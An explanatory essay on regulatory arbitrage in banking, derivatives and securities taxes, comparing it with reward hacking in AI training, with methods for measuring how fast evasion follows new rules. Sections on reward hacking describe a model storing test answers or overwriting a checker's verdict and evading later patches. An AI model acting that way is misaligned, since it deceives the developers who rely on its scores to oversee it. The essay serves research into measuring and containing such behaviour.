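# How fast do optimizing agents find ways round new rules? Evidence from financial regulation and what it says about AI systems

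## What is regulatory arbitrage, and why compare it with AI systems that game their rules?

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form, place, owner or timing of an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it, while its economic substance stays much the same. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in banking and tax, because it determines how much of a rule's intended effect survives. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since encountered a problem that looks similar. They train AI systems by scoring the systems' output, and the systems sometimes learn to earn high scores for work that nobody wanted. When the researchers correct the scoring, the systems may learn another way to score highly without doing the intended work.

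An invented example shows how regulatory arbitrage works. Suppose a government charges lenders a levy of 1% on every loan. A finance company has been lending customers $100 for a year and collecting $105 at the end, so the levy would cost it $1 a loan. Instead of lending, it now buys a customer's delivery van for $100 and signs a contract under which the customer buys the van back for $105 a year later. The customer keeps the van throughout. Both parties pay and receive the same sums on the same days as they would with a loan, but the levy doesn't apply because the deal is, on paper, a sale and a repurchase. If the extra paperwork costs 20 cents, the company saves 80 cents on each deal.

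Legal scholars emphasise different things when they define regulatory arbitrage. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, repeats his 1997 definition, in which people design a transaction specifically to cut costs or capture profits that arise from differences between rules. Victor Fleischer's 2010 definition focuses on the gap between a deal's economic substance and its regulatory treatment. The van contract fits both definitions. The gap is more useful for measurement, because an outsider can compare two sets of cash flows more easily than they can work out a firm's intentions.

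Partnoy also explains why these gaps last. Ordinary arbitrage destroys its own profits, because traders who buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive push the two prices together. In his example of regulatory arbitrage, a financial institution holds a share worth $100 and must keep extra capital against it, at a cost of $1. A derivative, a contract whose value follows that of the share, gives the same economic position with a capital cost of only 50 cents. The position costs $101 in one form and $100.50 in the other. Trading cannot close this gap because the rule creates it, so it can remain profitable until somebody changes the rule, even long after the whole market has heard of it.

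### Four responses to a rule

The finance company could have complied by paying the levy, and would probably then have made fewer loans at a higher price. It could also have closed its loan business. Instead it used the van contract, which is lawful avoidance, at least if the courts accept it as a sale. Unlawful evasion would have been even simpler, since the company could have kept lending without reporting the loans.

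Lawyers use "evasion" only for unlawful responses to a rule. Here it means any response, lawful or not, that preserves the gain the rule's makers wanted to remove. This wider sense is convenient partly because the line between lawful and unlawful responses is hard to draw. *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?* (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart, 2014) describes how courts have had to devise tests to tell deals with a genuine business purpose from deals that companies do largely for the tax treatment. Partnoy thinks scholars should stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and should ask whether the parties reasonably believed that their deal deserved the lighter treatment.

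Suppose reported loans fall by 30% in the year after the levy. Honest compliance, closures, van contracts or concealment could each cause that fall. Someone who has only the tax authority's loan statistics cannot tell which happened, and may well conclude that the levy reduced debt when borrowers owe as much as ever. Telling these responses apart requires a second source of data, such as a count of vans that companies have sold and promised to buy back.

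Three times between 1973 and 1980, the Bank of England imposed a control on British banks that was nicknamed the corset. A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest, and the amount rose from 5% to 50% of the excess as the excess grew. The Bank of England explained how banks got round this in *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982). Instead of lending to a company, a bank guaranteed the company's own short-term IOU, or bill, and the company sold the bill to an investor outside the banking system. The bill was about as safe and as easy to sell as a certificate of deposit, but it wasn't counted in the controlled deposits or in the main measure of the money supply. The total value of these bills rose from £710 million in the third quarter of 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980,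 then fell below £500 million after the corset ended.

A bank that has restrained its lending and a bank that has moved its lending into bills look the same in the recorded figures. The Bank of England called the shift into bills "cosmetic", and could measure it only because somebody was already counting the bills. It also saw signs of real restraint, as banks bid less aggressively for large deposits while the corset was in force. But it conceded that nobody could know what would have happened without the corset, because each episode came with other measures, such as higher interest rates. Perhaps the most telling evidence is that the deposits the corset had controlled jumped by some 14% in the first month after abolition, which suggests that a good deal of business had only moved elsewhere while the controls lasted.

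### Bank capital requirements

Much of the research on evasion concerns another kind of rule, the capital requirement. A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing and partly with its owners' money, which bankers call capital. A capital requirement sets a minimum for the owners' part. At 8%, a bank with $100 of ordinary company loans must fund at least $8 of them with owners' money and may borrow the other $92. If $5 of the loans go bad, the owners bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the rule is meant to make capital take the first losses, before deposit insurance or any public rescue has to. The 8% figure comes from the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), an agreement among bank supervisors from twelve countries,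 and it is still the basic American minimum, with buffers on top. Calling capital "owners' money" is a slight simplification, because the 1988 agreement required only half of the 8% to be shareholders' equity and published reserves, and let certain long-term debts make up part of the rest.

The requirement applies to risk-weighted assets, so safer assets count for less. Most company loans count in full, most first mortgages at half their value and US government bonds at zero, so $100 of mortgages needs only $4 of capital. The weights are crude. In 1988 the Basel Committee used just five and admitted to "broad-brush judgements" in assigning them. A bank can therefore raise its expected return, with no change in required capital, by picking the riskier of two assets with the same weight. According to the Congressional Research Service, this is partly why banks held so many highly rated mortgage-backed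 securities before the 2008 crisis. Those securities then lost far more than expected. American regulators also set a leverage ratio, which counts every asset in full, as a backstop against this incentive.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known general statement about measures and control came out of monetary policy in the corset years. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the early 1970s central banks wanted lower inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for an intermediate target they might be able to manage. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls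 in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the failures seemed most extreme for exactly those measures that central banks had adopted as targets.

Charles Goodhart meant Goodhart's law as an offhand remark, and he has said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people know, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

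*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings, whose sales may well predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. These couples aren't trying to defeat the policy, whereas the banks and companies that used bills to escape the corset were looking for whatever the control left out. That deliberate search is the mechanism that matters for regulatory arbitrage. Goodhart's law covers both mechanisms, but it doesn't specify when the relationship will collapse or by how much, which rule-makers need to know.

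Goodhart's own career suggests that the general warning settles little. In a 1969 internal Bank note, quoted in *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart 2014), he objected that a control on banks' lending commitments would leave excessive room for "evasion/avoidance", but four years later he helped to devise the corset.

### Reward hacking, patches and patch decay

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward or test without doing what the designers intended. For example, a developer who wants a model to write a program that sorts lists might base the reward on how the program does on ten sample lists. After enough training, the model may produce a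 program that passes every check by storing the ten correct answers and printing them, without sorting anything. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, mention forms that earlier research had documented, including flattery and padding where the reward reflects human preferences, and answers that satisfy an automatic checker instead of the task.

The obvious remedy is to test the program on fresh lists. This is a patch, meaning a change to a rule, reward or test that closes a known loophole. Stored answers immediately stop earning reward. With further training, though, the model may find another way to cheat, such as writing a program that overwrites the checker's verdict. Suppose that 30% of the model's programs cheated before the patch, 2% just after it and 16% a month later. The patch initially cut cheating by 28 percentage points, but half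 of that reduction was lost within a month. Patch decay is the loss of a patch's intended effect over time as agents find ways round it.

The Bank of England had described much the same thing in 1982 without using the name. It doubted that bringing the bills under the corset would have helped, because channels that were harder to measure, such as companies lending directly to one another, might have grown in their place. It thought a temporary control could have a real effect, because parallel markets take time to emerge while people pay the set-up costs and learn how to use them. One could even argue that direct controls need changing every few years to stay effective. Kane (1981) built a theory on such rounds of rule and response in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*.

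### The likeness and the differences

Several AI researchers have compared AI systems' goals with laws. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals to that of writing laws without loopholes. Bengio and colleagues note that people often go to great lengths to satisfy the letter of a law but not its spirit when they benefit from doing so. They also cite Goodhart's law to explain why a small ambiguity in an instruction may do little harm until a system with a lot of computing power exploits it when planning. Liu and colleagues, who built simulated rule systems to test the idea, say that regulations and reward functions have a similar structure, because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave part of their purpose unstated.

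| | Bank capital rule | Reward for a sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Written measure | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Score on the sample lists |
| Purpose | Banks that can absorb their losses | A program that sorts any list |
| Agent that searches | The bank's managers, traders and lawyers | The model, under training |
| Loophole | Riskier assets at the same weight | The same ten lists every time |
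| Patch | A leverage ratio that ignores weights | Fresh lists |

In finance, the aims behind a rule are sometimes stated. The Basel Committee wrote down that it wanted a sounder banking system and fairer competition between banks of different countries. But the common standard it set was a ratio, and a bank can meet the ratio while working against those aims.

The differences between bankers and AI models may matter more than the similarities. A banker who restructures a loan usually knows what the rule is for and expects to make money by getting round it. A model may have no representation of the rule's purpose, but if a cheat appears by chance and scores well, training makes it more common. Bankers can also be fined, imprisoned or stripped of their licences, and judges can look past the form of a deal. A model faces none of these penalties, and an automatic scorer registers only what its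 designers built it to register.

AI systems can also search for loopholes faster than banks can. A bank has to pay lawyers, find counterparties and persuade its own managers before it learns whether a scheme works, while a training run can score thousands of attempts without any of that. Loopholes also spread more easily among AI systems. Bankers pass schemes on through advisers, job moves and imitation, but every copy of a trained model starts with whatever habits the training left in it. Bengio and colleagues list running many copies in parallel as one advantage an AI system could have over people. However, rule-writers are also faster in AI. A developer can change a reward in an afternoon, whereas the Basel Committee gave banks about four and a half years to reach the 8% minimum capital ratio.

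Whether financial experience can help forecast how long a patch will last depends on questions that Goodhart's law doesn't answer. How soon after a rule changes do people find a way round it, and how much does the workaround cost them? How strongly does their response depend on the money at stake? Could anyone have predicted the loophole before the first firm used it? And does any of this apply to AI models, whose capability (their general performance on difficult tasks) keeps rising while the patch stays the same?

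## How can evasion be measured when the people doing it hide it?

Firms rarely report their own evasion, so economists usually infer it from data collected for other purposes. For example, lending by a bank's unregulated rivals may rise just as the bank's own lending falls, or unusually many banks may stop growing just below a size limit. Either inference depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and making that estimate is most of the technical difficulty.

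### Five quantities

The response lag is the date of the first measurable evasion minus the date of the rule, but a rule has at least two dates. Suppose a government announces a levy on 1 March, the levy takes effect on 1 September, and the first van contracts appear on 1 October. The lag is seven months from the announcement and one month from the effective date. If the contracts appear on 1 June instead, the lags are three months and minus three months.

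The leakage share is the extra activity a rule causes outside its reach, divided by the activity it removes inside. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, estimated it for British banks between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank supervisor, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated and changed it from time to time. These changes didn't bind British branches of foreign banks, which answered to their home supervisors. When a higher requirement led the regulated banks to cut lending by 1%, the branches raised theirs by about 3%.

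The branches' lending averaged £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the regulated banks, but there were 173 branches and only 104 regulated banks. A 1% cut therefore removed £95 million per regulated bank, or about £9.9 billion in total, while a 3% rise added about £19 million per branch, or £3.3 billion. The branches thus replaced about a third of the lost lending. Aiyar and colleagues think the true share was probably higher, since companies could also borrow from abroad or raise money in the capital markets.

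An elasticity is the percentage change in a behaviour divided by the percentage change in the incentive. If a levy rises from 1% to 1.1%, a 10% increase, and the number of van contracts grows by 5%, the elasticity of evasion is 0.5. Aiyar and colleagues estimate that regulated banks' lending has an elasticity of roughly −0.7 with respect to the required capital ratio, so raising the ratio from 10% to 11% would cut their lending by about 7%. After accounting for leakage to other lenders, total lending would respond only about two-thirds as strongly.

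Excess mass is how many more firms there are just inside a threshold than we would expect, often given as a share of the expected number. If we would expect 40 banks with assets between $9 billion and $10 billion from the general pattern of bank sizes, and there are 58, the excess is 18 banks, or 45%.

The remaining effect after *t* periods is R(t) = E(t)/E(0), where E(0) is the rule's initial effect and E(t) is its effect at time *t*. If a control first cuts borrowing by £100 million, and the cut is down to £80 million six months later, R is 0.8. If the effect keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, then R(t) = e^(−λt), and the half-life, the time until half the effect has gone, is ln 2/λ, or about 19 months in this example. The constant rate is a strong assumption. If leakage levels off at a third, R stays at 0.67 indefinitely and there is no half-life. R would also drop suddenly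 if one law firm sold the same scheme to the whole market in a week.

### Comparing firms with and without the rule

The most common research design is difference in differences. The researcher measures how much an outcome changed for firms a rule affects, then subtracts the change over the same period for similar firms it doesn't affect.

The Community Reinvestment Act, an American law of 1977, encourages banks to lend to certain groups in their communities. From 1995, banks with more than $250 million in assets faced broader examinations, every two years instead of every five. *Strategically Staying Small* (Jacelly Cespedes, Jordan Nickerson and Carlos Parra, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) compares banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in 1994, which had the most reason to stop growing, with other banks below $350 million. Growth in the first group fell by 4.4 percentage points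 relative to the second.

That figure measures the rule's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the rule. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) calls this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe what the affected banks would have done after 1995 without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. These two groups did, and the gap between them opened in 1995.

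The comparison group must also be unaffected by the rule, and evasion tends to break this condition. Suppose regulated and unregulated lenders each have £100 million of loans. A new rule cuts the regulated lenders' loans to £90 million, and £5 million of that business moves to the unregulated lenders, who now have £105 million. Difference in differences gives a fall of £15 million, but the regulated lenders lost £10 million and total lending fell by only £5 million. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) works out this bias for policies whose effects reach nearby places.

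One remedy is to put those a rule may affect indirectly in a third group, separate from the treated and comparison groups. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how a study of new industrial plants kept neighbouring counties out of the comparison group, then compared them with more distant counties to estimate the spillover. In banking, the equivalent of neighbouring counties is lenders that serve the same customers. Aiyar and colleagues matched each foreign branch to the regulated banks according to the industries it lent to. For example, a branch that lent mostly to builders counted as exposed when builders' usual banks faced higher requirements.

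They had to assume that the FSA's decisions affected the branches only through what regulated banks lent, and that the FSA wasn't reacting to lending. The second assumption is fairly believable, because the FSA's reviews concentrated on organisation, systems and reporting, and changes in a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement.

Early responses cause a different problem. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, writes the true effect as

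true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − difference in trends.

Early responses to a rule can bias estimates of its effect in either direction. If banks move £10 million out of a rule's reach, but move £4 million of it between the announcement and the effective date, a researcher who uses the eve of the effective date as the baseline finds only £6 million. If lenders make an extra £4 million of loans before a levy and then lend £6 million less than normal, the measured fall is £10 million. An early gap between the affected and comparison groups might be an early response or the result of a badly chosen comparison group, and data from before the rule cannot show which. Fenaroli proves that without limits on how large the early response and the comparison error could be, the data are compatible with any true effect.

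Researchers usually assume "no anticipation", meaning that people don't act on the news of a decision before it is implemented. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) points out that the standard formula for this assumption, taken literally, means only that the future cannot affect the past. The paper therefore treats the decision and its implementation as separate events, each with its own effects. The decision is usually the more informative starting point for measuring the speed of evasion, because that is when lawyers can start looking for ways round the rule.

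### Counting firms just below a threshold

When a rule starts at a fixed size, researchers can look for evasion without a comparison group by counting the firms on each side of the threshold. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) did this for the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law that imposed tougher rules at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets. Before the law, there were 109 banks with $10–11 billion of assets for every 100 with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were 42. As a check, they looked for bunching just below $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rule began, and found none. Bunching below the real thresholds began to appear almost as soon as the law passed.

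This method works only if bank sizes would have followed a smooth pattern without the rule. Estimating an elasticity from the bunching requires further assumptions. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, write the bunching mass as B = F(k + Δy) − F(k). Here k is the threshold (in logarithms), F(x) is the share of people or firms that would have been below x without the rule, and Δy is how far the furthest of them moved to reach the threshold. The elasticity depends on Δy, but the researcher observes only B. If 6% of firms bunch, they may have come from a $200 million range that would have held 3% of firms per $100 million, or from a $300 million range that would have held 2% per $100 million.

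A notch, which is a sudden jump in cost at the threshold, leaves a gap above the line, and the width of the gap indicates how far firms moved to get below it. A kink, where only the rate changes, leaves no gap, and Bertanha and colleagues show that any elasticity can then fit the data unless the researcher restricts the shape of F. These restrictions affect the estimate. For an American tax credit, the usual method gives an elasticity of 1.10 for married self-employed people, and their own method gives 0.72. Even at a notch, the gap isn't empty, as the 42 banks above the Dodd–Frank line show, because some firms can't adjust or don't bother.

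Bunching can also bias a difference-in-differences study of the same rule. Alvero and colleagues compared legal, auditing and similar expenses at banks above and below $10 billion and found no significant increase from Dodd–Frank. They don't conclude that the law cost banks nothing, because a bank that shrinks to avoid a rule doesn't pay to comply with it.

### Dating a break

When researchers have only one series of figures, they can estimate when its trend changed. They split the series at each possible date, fit one line to the data before it and another to the data after, and add up the squared errors. The date with the smallest total is the estimated break. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) gives the procedure for estimating several breaks at once, with a confidence interval for each.

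*Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2023) examines collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool other debts and pay some investors before others. An American regulation called the Recourse Rule cut the capital that banks needed against the top-rated slices to 1.6%, from as much as 8%. This rule created an opportunity instead of removing one, but the dating problem is the same. Miller dates the first break in commercial banks' CDO issuance to 17 October 2001, give or take a day. Regulators published the final rule on 23 October (25 October elsewhere in the paper), and it took effect on 29 November. The break therefore came six days before publication and 43 days before the rule took effect, but about 19 months after regulators proposed the main change in March 2000.

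Investment banks, which the rule did not cover, had no break until August 2002. This supports Miller's view that the rule mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the exact dates suggest. The data begin in January 2001, and Miller required at least 177 daily observations on each side of a break, so the method could not have detected a break before about mid-September 2001. Miller also used a running total, in which each day's figure contains all the earlier ones. Errors in such a series tend to persist, so an interval of three days is probably too narrow. According to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), standard intervals are too narrow for small breaks in any case.

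The method also works best when behaviour changes abruptly. If firms adopt a scheme gradually, the best-fitting break comes some time after the first one started using it.

### Conduct and signal

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) defines a measure of how many firms stay just within the law. Let θ be the legal limit on some risk and r a firm's actual risk, so a firm complies when r is no greater than θ. The boundary mass B is the share of firms for which θ − r lies between zero and a small margin ε. If 20 of 80 firms are within this margin, B is 0.25. Unlike excess mass, B includes firms that would have been near the limit anyway, so only a change in B, or a difference from some expected value, is evidence of evasion.

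A regulator usually sees only a reading of r, from an inspection or a filed return, and readings contain errors. Suppose 20 firms in 100 are actually within the margin, but a crude test puts only 14 there. (Errors also move some firms into the margin, but where firms cluster, more are moved out than in.) If the regulator then buys a better test and finds all 20, clustering seems to have risen by more than 40%, although no firm has done anything differently.

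He built a computer simulation of firms and regulators that records both versions, which he calls conduct boundary mass and signal boundary mass. When he made only the signal more precise, signal boundary mass rose from 0.281 to 0.370, while conduct boundary mass rose only from 0.367 to 0.376. The comparison is rough because the runs had different numbers of repetitions. Real data often mix the two. A self-employed person can reach a tax threshold by working less or by reporting less, and the tax return looks the same either way.

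### Which way the record leans

A loophole enters the record only when an outsider notices it. The first recorded use is therefore later than the real one, which makes evasion look slower than it was. Loopholes that nobody notices also make evasion look slower, because the rules they get round are recorded as never evaded. Among noticed loopholes, though, those that spread quickly are probably over-represented, because a scheme that most of a market adopts within six months is easier to spot than one that three firms use quietly for ten years.

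Most failed attempts to get round a rule leave no trace. Suppose 100 firms each spend a year looking for a loophole and one succeeds. The record contains one loophole and a lag of one year. That lag is correct for the market as a whole, but anyone who treats it as the time a typical firm needs will greatly overestimate how fast firms find loopholes. The error becomes serious when a forecast involves many more attempts, as it would for an AI model in training.

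Early responses can bias the estimate in either direction. If the baseline period already includes them, evasion looks weak or late. If the researcher identifies them but measures the lag from the rule's effective date, the lag is near zero or negative. This leaves out months of preparation, so evasion looks faster than it was.

Rules that nobody evades make less interesting papers, so they are easily left out of the evidence. If firms get round four of ten new rules within a year and the other six hold for a decade, economists who study only the four will publish a lag of one year, and evasion will look universal. To avoid this, a researcher would have to list all ten rules before looking for evasion and record the lag for the other six as "at least ten years". Without such a list, published lags are better evidence of how quickly firms evaded the rules they did evade than of how likely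 they were to evade a rule at all.

### What AI developers can log

The simulation by He produced 2,880,000 rows of data, recording each firm's action, true conduct, signal and profit in every period. No bank supervisor has comparable data, but an AI developer can come close, because a training program can store every attempt and its reward, including the failures.

| Measure | Counterpart in training or test logs | Difficulty |
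|---|---|---|
| Response lag | Training steps from a patch to the first rewarded cheat | Usually no announcement date |
| Leakage share | Rise in other kinds of cheating, divided by the fall in the patched kind | Somebody must sort cheats into kinds |
| Elasticity | Percentage change in cheating for a 1% change in its reward | Needs repeated runs with different rewards |
| Boundary mass | Share of answers that only just meet a limit, such as a time limit | Needs a score with a threshold |
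| Remaining effect | Cheating prevented at step *t*, divided by cheating prevented just after the patch | Needs an unpatched copy for comparison |

Having an unpatched copy to compare against is an advantage over finance. A developer can train several copies of a model from the same starting point, patch the reward for half of them and compare the two groups, which greatly reduces the need to assume parallel trends.

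Conduct is still hard to measure. The log contains the exact score, but the score is only a signal of conduct, as it was for the sorting program with stored answers. To count cheats, the developer needs a second check that doesn't affect the reward, though a cheat that passes both checks will still be logged as good work.

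## How fast do financial firms respond to a new rule?

Firms have got round some financial rules within days and others only after years, and in several cases they acted before the rule took effect. One explanation is that speed depends mainly on whether a close substitute for the regulated activity already exists. Firms only have to switch if there is one, but otherwise somebody has to invent it, get it licensed and sell it.

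### From swaps to futures over a weekend

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price. Suppose a power station uses one to fix the price of 10,000 units of January gas at $3 each. If the market price turns out to be $3.40, the other party pays the power station $4,000. A futures contract, which is standardized and traded on an exchange, can produce the same $4,000.

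The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 treated swaps and futures differently. It required standardised swaps to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. It also required swap dealers to register and accept heavier duties. As the lawyer Endrud explained in *Energy Alert*, a firm could avoid registering if it dealt in less than $8 billion of swaps in any 12 months. Futures didn't count towards this limit.

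IntercontinentalExchange (ICE) ran a large market in energy swaps and already cleared many of them through its own clearing house. On 30 July 2012 it said it would turn all of these cleared swaps into futures the following January. In the announcement, *IntercontinentalExchange to Transition Cleared Energy Swaps to Futures in January 2013* (2012), ICE's president, Chuck Vice, said the new rules would make swaps more costly and complex, both in absolute terms and relative to futures.

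Two weeks later, on 13 August, regulators published their legal definition of a swap, which meant that the first duties for swap dealers would begin on 12 October. On 4 September ICE brought the conversion forward to 15 October, citing its customers' "strong preference" (*IntercontinentalExchange to Transition Cleared Energy Swaps to Futures in October*, 2012). It then asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, for permission to move customers' open positions in gas, power and environmental contracts. The CFTC agreed on 9 October (*Order of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Concerning the Transfer of Energy Contracts*, 2012).

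ICE (2012) reported that over the weekend after Friday the 12th it moved the open positions into "identical futures contracts", so customers' swaps had become futures by Monday. Osipovich, in *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives*, counts some 800 converted contracts. On the same day CME Group, a rival exchange company in Chicago, offered a similar conversion for about 500 more.

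The lag is three days measured from the first dealer duties, nine weeks from the definition and nearly 27 months from the Act. The three days show how closely ICE timed the switch to the moment when dealing in swaps became more expensive. The 77 days between ICE's first announcement and the conversion are a better guide to how much work the switch took, but even they understate it, because ICE already owned futures exchanges and a clearing house.

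The conversion was also incomplete. Some oil trades still began as swaps that immediately became futures, and the CFTC counted even those momentary swaps towards the $8 billion threshold. ICE (2012) therefore planned another change to its oil market for 7 January 2013. Swaps that didn't go through a clearing house stayed swaps. A year after the conversion, ICE (2013) was preparing to move them to a new trading platform that met the Dodd–Frank rules.

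People disagreed about whether this was arbitrage. Davis Polk's *Regulation Through Substitution as Policy Tool* describes supporters who welcomed a move from opaque swap markets to more transparent futures markets, and opponents who thought it thwarted Congress. Litan and Riley (2013), in *Futurization of Swaps*, side with the opponents. Futures needed less collateral than swaps, and exchanges could wait ten minutes to report futures prices, while the planned swap rules required immediate reporting. They argue that Congress would not have ordered an elaborate set of rules for swaps alone if it had wanted swaps to become futures. They concede that futures are exchange-traded and centrally cleared, which is much of what Dodd–Frank was meant to achieve.

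Regulators were partly responsible for the incentive to move from swaps to futures. In *Ice move from swaps to futures unlikely to be last, says O'Malia*, a CFTC commissioner blamed the move on unclear swap rules. Lofchie (2012) reports the view of Craig Pirrong, an academic and blogger, that the transition was in name only and that unequal treatment of equivalent products had caused it (*ICE to Transition Cleared Energy Swaps to Futures in October*).

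Both readings are partly right. The converted contracts were already going through a clearing house, so the public neither gained nor lost on clearing. Customers did avoid the extra collateral, the dealer threshold and the faster price reporting. That is evasion in the wide sense, even though the regulator approved the transfer.

### Responding before a rule is final

ICE acted before regulators had finished most of the rules. Banks did something similar with Basel III, the international agreement that raised capital requirements after the 2008 crisis. *When and how do firms respond to proposed regulation?* (2020) examines the years in which authorities discussed, adopted and implemented the agreement. Affected banks lobbied against the proposal, strategically changed their financial reporting, and later changed their business models, all before rule-makers had finished. The paper concludes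 that studies of such rules should probably start from the announcement.

This order makes sense if banks try the easiest response first, since a bank can change how it presents its figures faster than it can leave a line of business. However, the later business changes were what the proposal was meant to bring about, so at least some of the response before the final rule was compliance. Counting all of it as evasion would overstate how quickly and how much banks evaded the rule.

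American commercial banks' CDO issuance also shifted, in October 2001, before the Recourse Rule cut the capital they had to hold against the top-rated slices. Miller found a break in worldwide issuance close to the same date.

Banks had years to prepare. Regulators had proposed linking capital to credit ratings in 1997 and again in 2000, and the four large bank groups that issued these CDOs had all submitted comments. The product also already existed. Miller traces the first deals of this kind to 1987, when the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert pooled risky company bonds.

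A bank that bought the top-rated slices in 2000 would have had to hold the old, higher amount of capital against them until the rule changed, and the final rule might have differed from the proposal. A bank facing a new restriction has less reason to wait. Banks' incentive to wait for this rule may explain why the break came so long after the second proposal and only about eleven weeks before the rule took effect on 1 January 2002, though Miller's data begin too late to rule out an earlier shift.

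### Sweden's taxes on shares and bonds

Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 and bond trading from 1989. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) compares the responses, which were very different.

The Swedish government announced the share tax on 24 October 1983 and introduced it ten weeks later. Buyer and seller each paid 0.5% of the price, and this rate rose to 1% each in July 1986. The tax applied to Swedish brokers' services, so a foreign investor could avoid it by trading Volvo shares through a broker in London. Swedish investors found this harder because they had to set up a home or company abroad and pay three times the combined tax on a purchase and sale when they moved the money out.

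Share prices reacted immediately. The Swedish market fell 2.2% on the day the tax was announced (Umlauf 1993, *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, cited by Campbell and Froot). Investors took much longer to avoid the tax. According to their records, large American institutions paid an average of 1.36% in tax on a purchase and sale of Swedish shares in 1987, when the full rate was 2%. By 1990 they paid only 0.26%, although the full rate had not changed, so they were still finding ways to avoid the tax six years after it began. Their trading in Swedish shares hardly fell relative to their trading elsewhere, so they had mostly changed brokers or markets instead of trading less.

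Trading in the market as a whole also drifted abroad, but less strongly. Stockholm's share of trading in a group of large Swedish companies fell from 61% in 1988 to 52% in 1991, then recovered to 56% in 1992, after the tax had ended. Campbell and Froot had no figures from before 1988, so they couldn't see when the move started. They think it was slow because brokers abroad needed time to build up staff and expertise. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, note that the move became especially clear after Sweden lifted its controls on capital leaving the country, which suggests that those controls had been keeping some of the trading in Sweden.

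The bond tax was a response to a scandal in early 1987, when the city of Stockholm and the insurance company Folksam lost hundreds of millions of kronor on interest-rate futures and options. That September the chairman of the trade union council, who also chaired Folksam, proposed a tax on the money market, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Somebody who bought and sold a bond with more than five years to run paid a total of 0.03% in tax, about a sixty-seventh of the rate on shares.

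In the first week of the tax, bond trading was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987, and trading in bond and bill futures was down about 98%. Options trading practically disappeared. Much of the fall in futures had come before the tax began, perhaps because traders don't want to hold contracts they expect to have trouble selling later. Barr and Sellin put money-market turnover at 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 and 532 billion in 1989, a fall of 70%.

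Some people simply traded less, so not all of that was evasion. But traders also had untaxed substitutes within Sweden. Company debentures were exempt, and two parties could trade variable-rate notes without a broker. Traders replaced interest-rate futures with forward rate agreements, which are private contracts that fix the interest rate for a future period. By mid-1989 they had standardised these agreements to fall on the same dates as the old futures. The Finance Ministry had expected the tax to raise 1,500 million kronor a year, but it raised about 50 million. The government abolished the tax after fifteen months, and trading recovered.

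Campbell and Froot conclude that bond trading moved faster because substitutes for bonds were so easy to create. This is good evidence for their explanation, because both taxes were in the same country and the larger one produced the slower response. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because bond traders had about fifteen months' warning, against ten weeks for share traders, and had watched people avoid the share tax for years. Bond traders also tend to work on thin margins, so a 0.03% tax may have taken a large part of the profit on a trade.

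### Regulation Q and money market funds

American depositors took far longer to get round Regulation Q, the Federal Reserve rule that capped the interest banks could pay on savings. Congress authorised the caps in 1933, but for about three decades they made little difference because market rates were mostly low. In the second half of the 1960s market rates rose well above the caps, and savers began to lose out by keeping their money in the bank.

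Large banks and their corporate customers adapted fairly quickly. When companies withdrew big deposits in 1969 to earn more elsewhere, banks replaced much of the money by borrowing from their own branches abroad, where the caps didn't apply. That borrowing roughly doubled in a year. A family with $2,000 in savings had fewer options, and in 1970 it lost the option of buying short-term Treasury bills when the Treasury raised the minimum purchase from $1,000 to $10,000.

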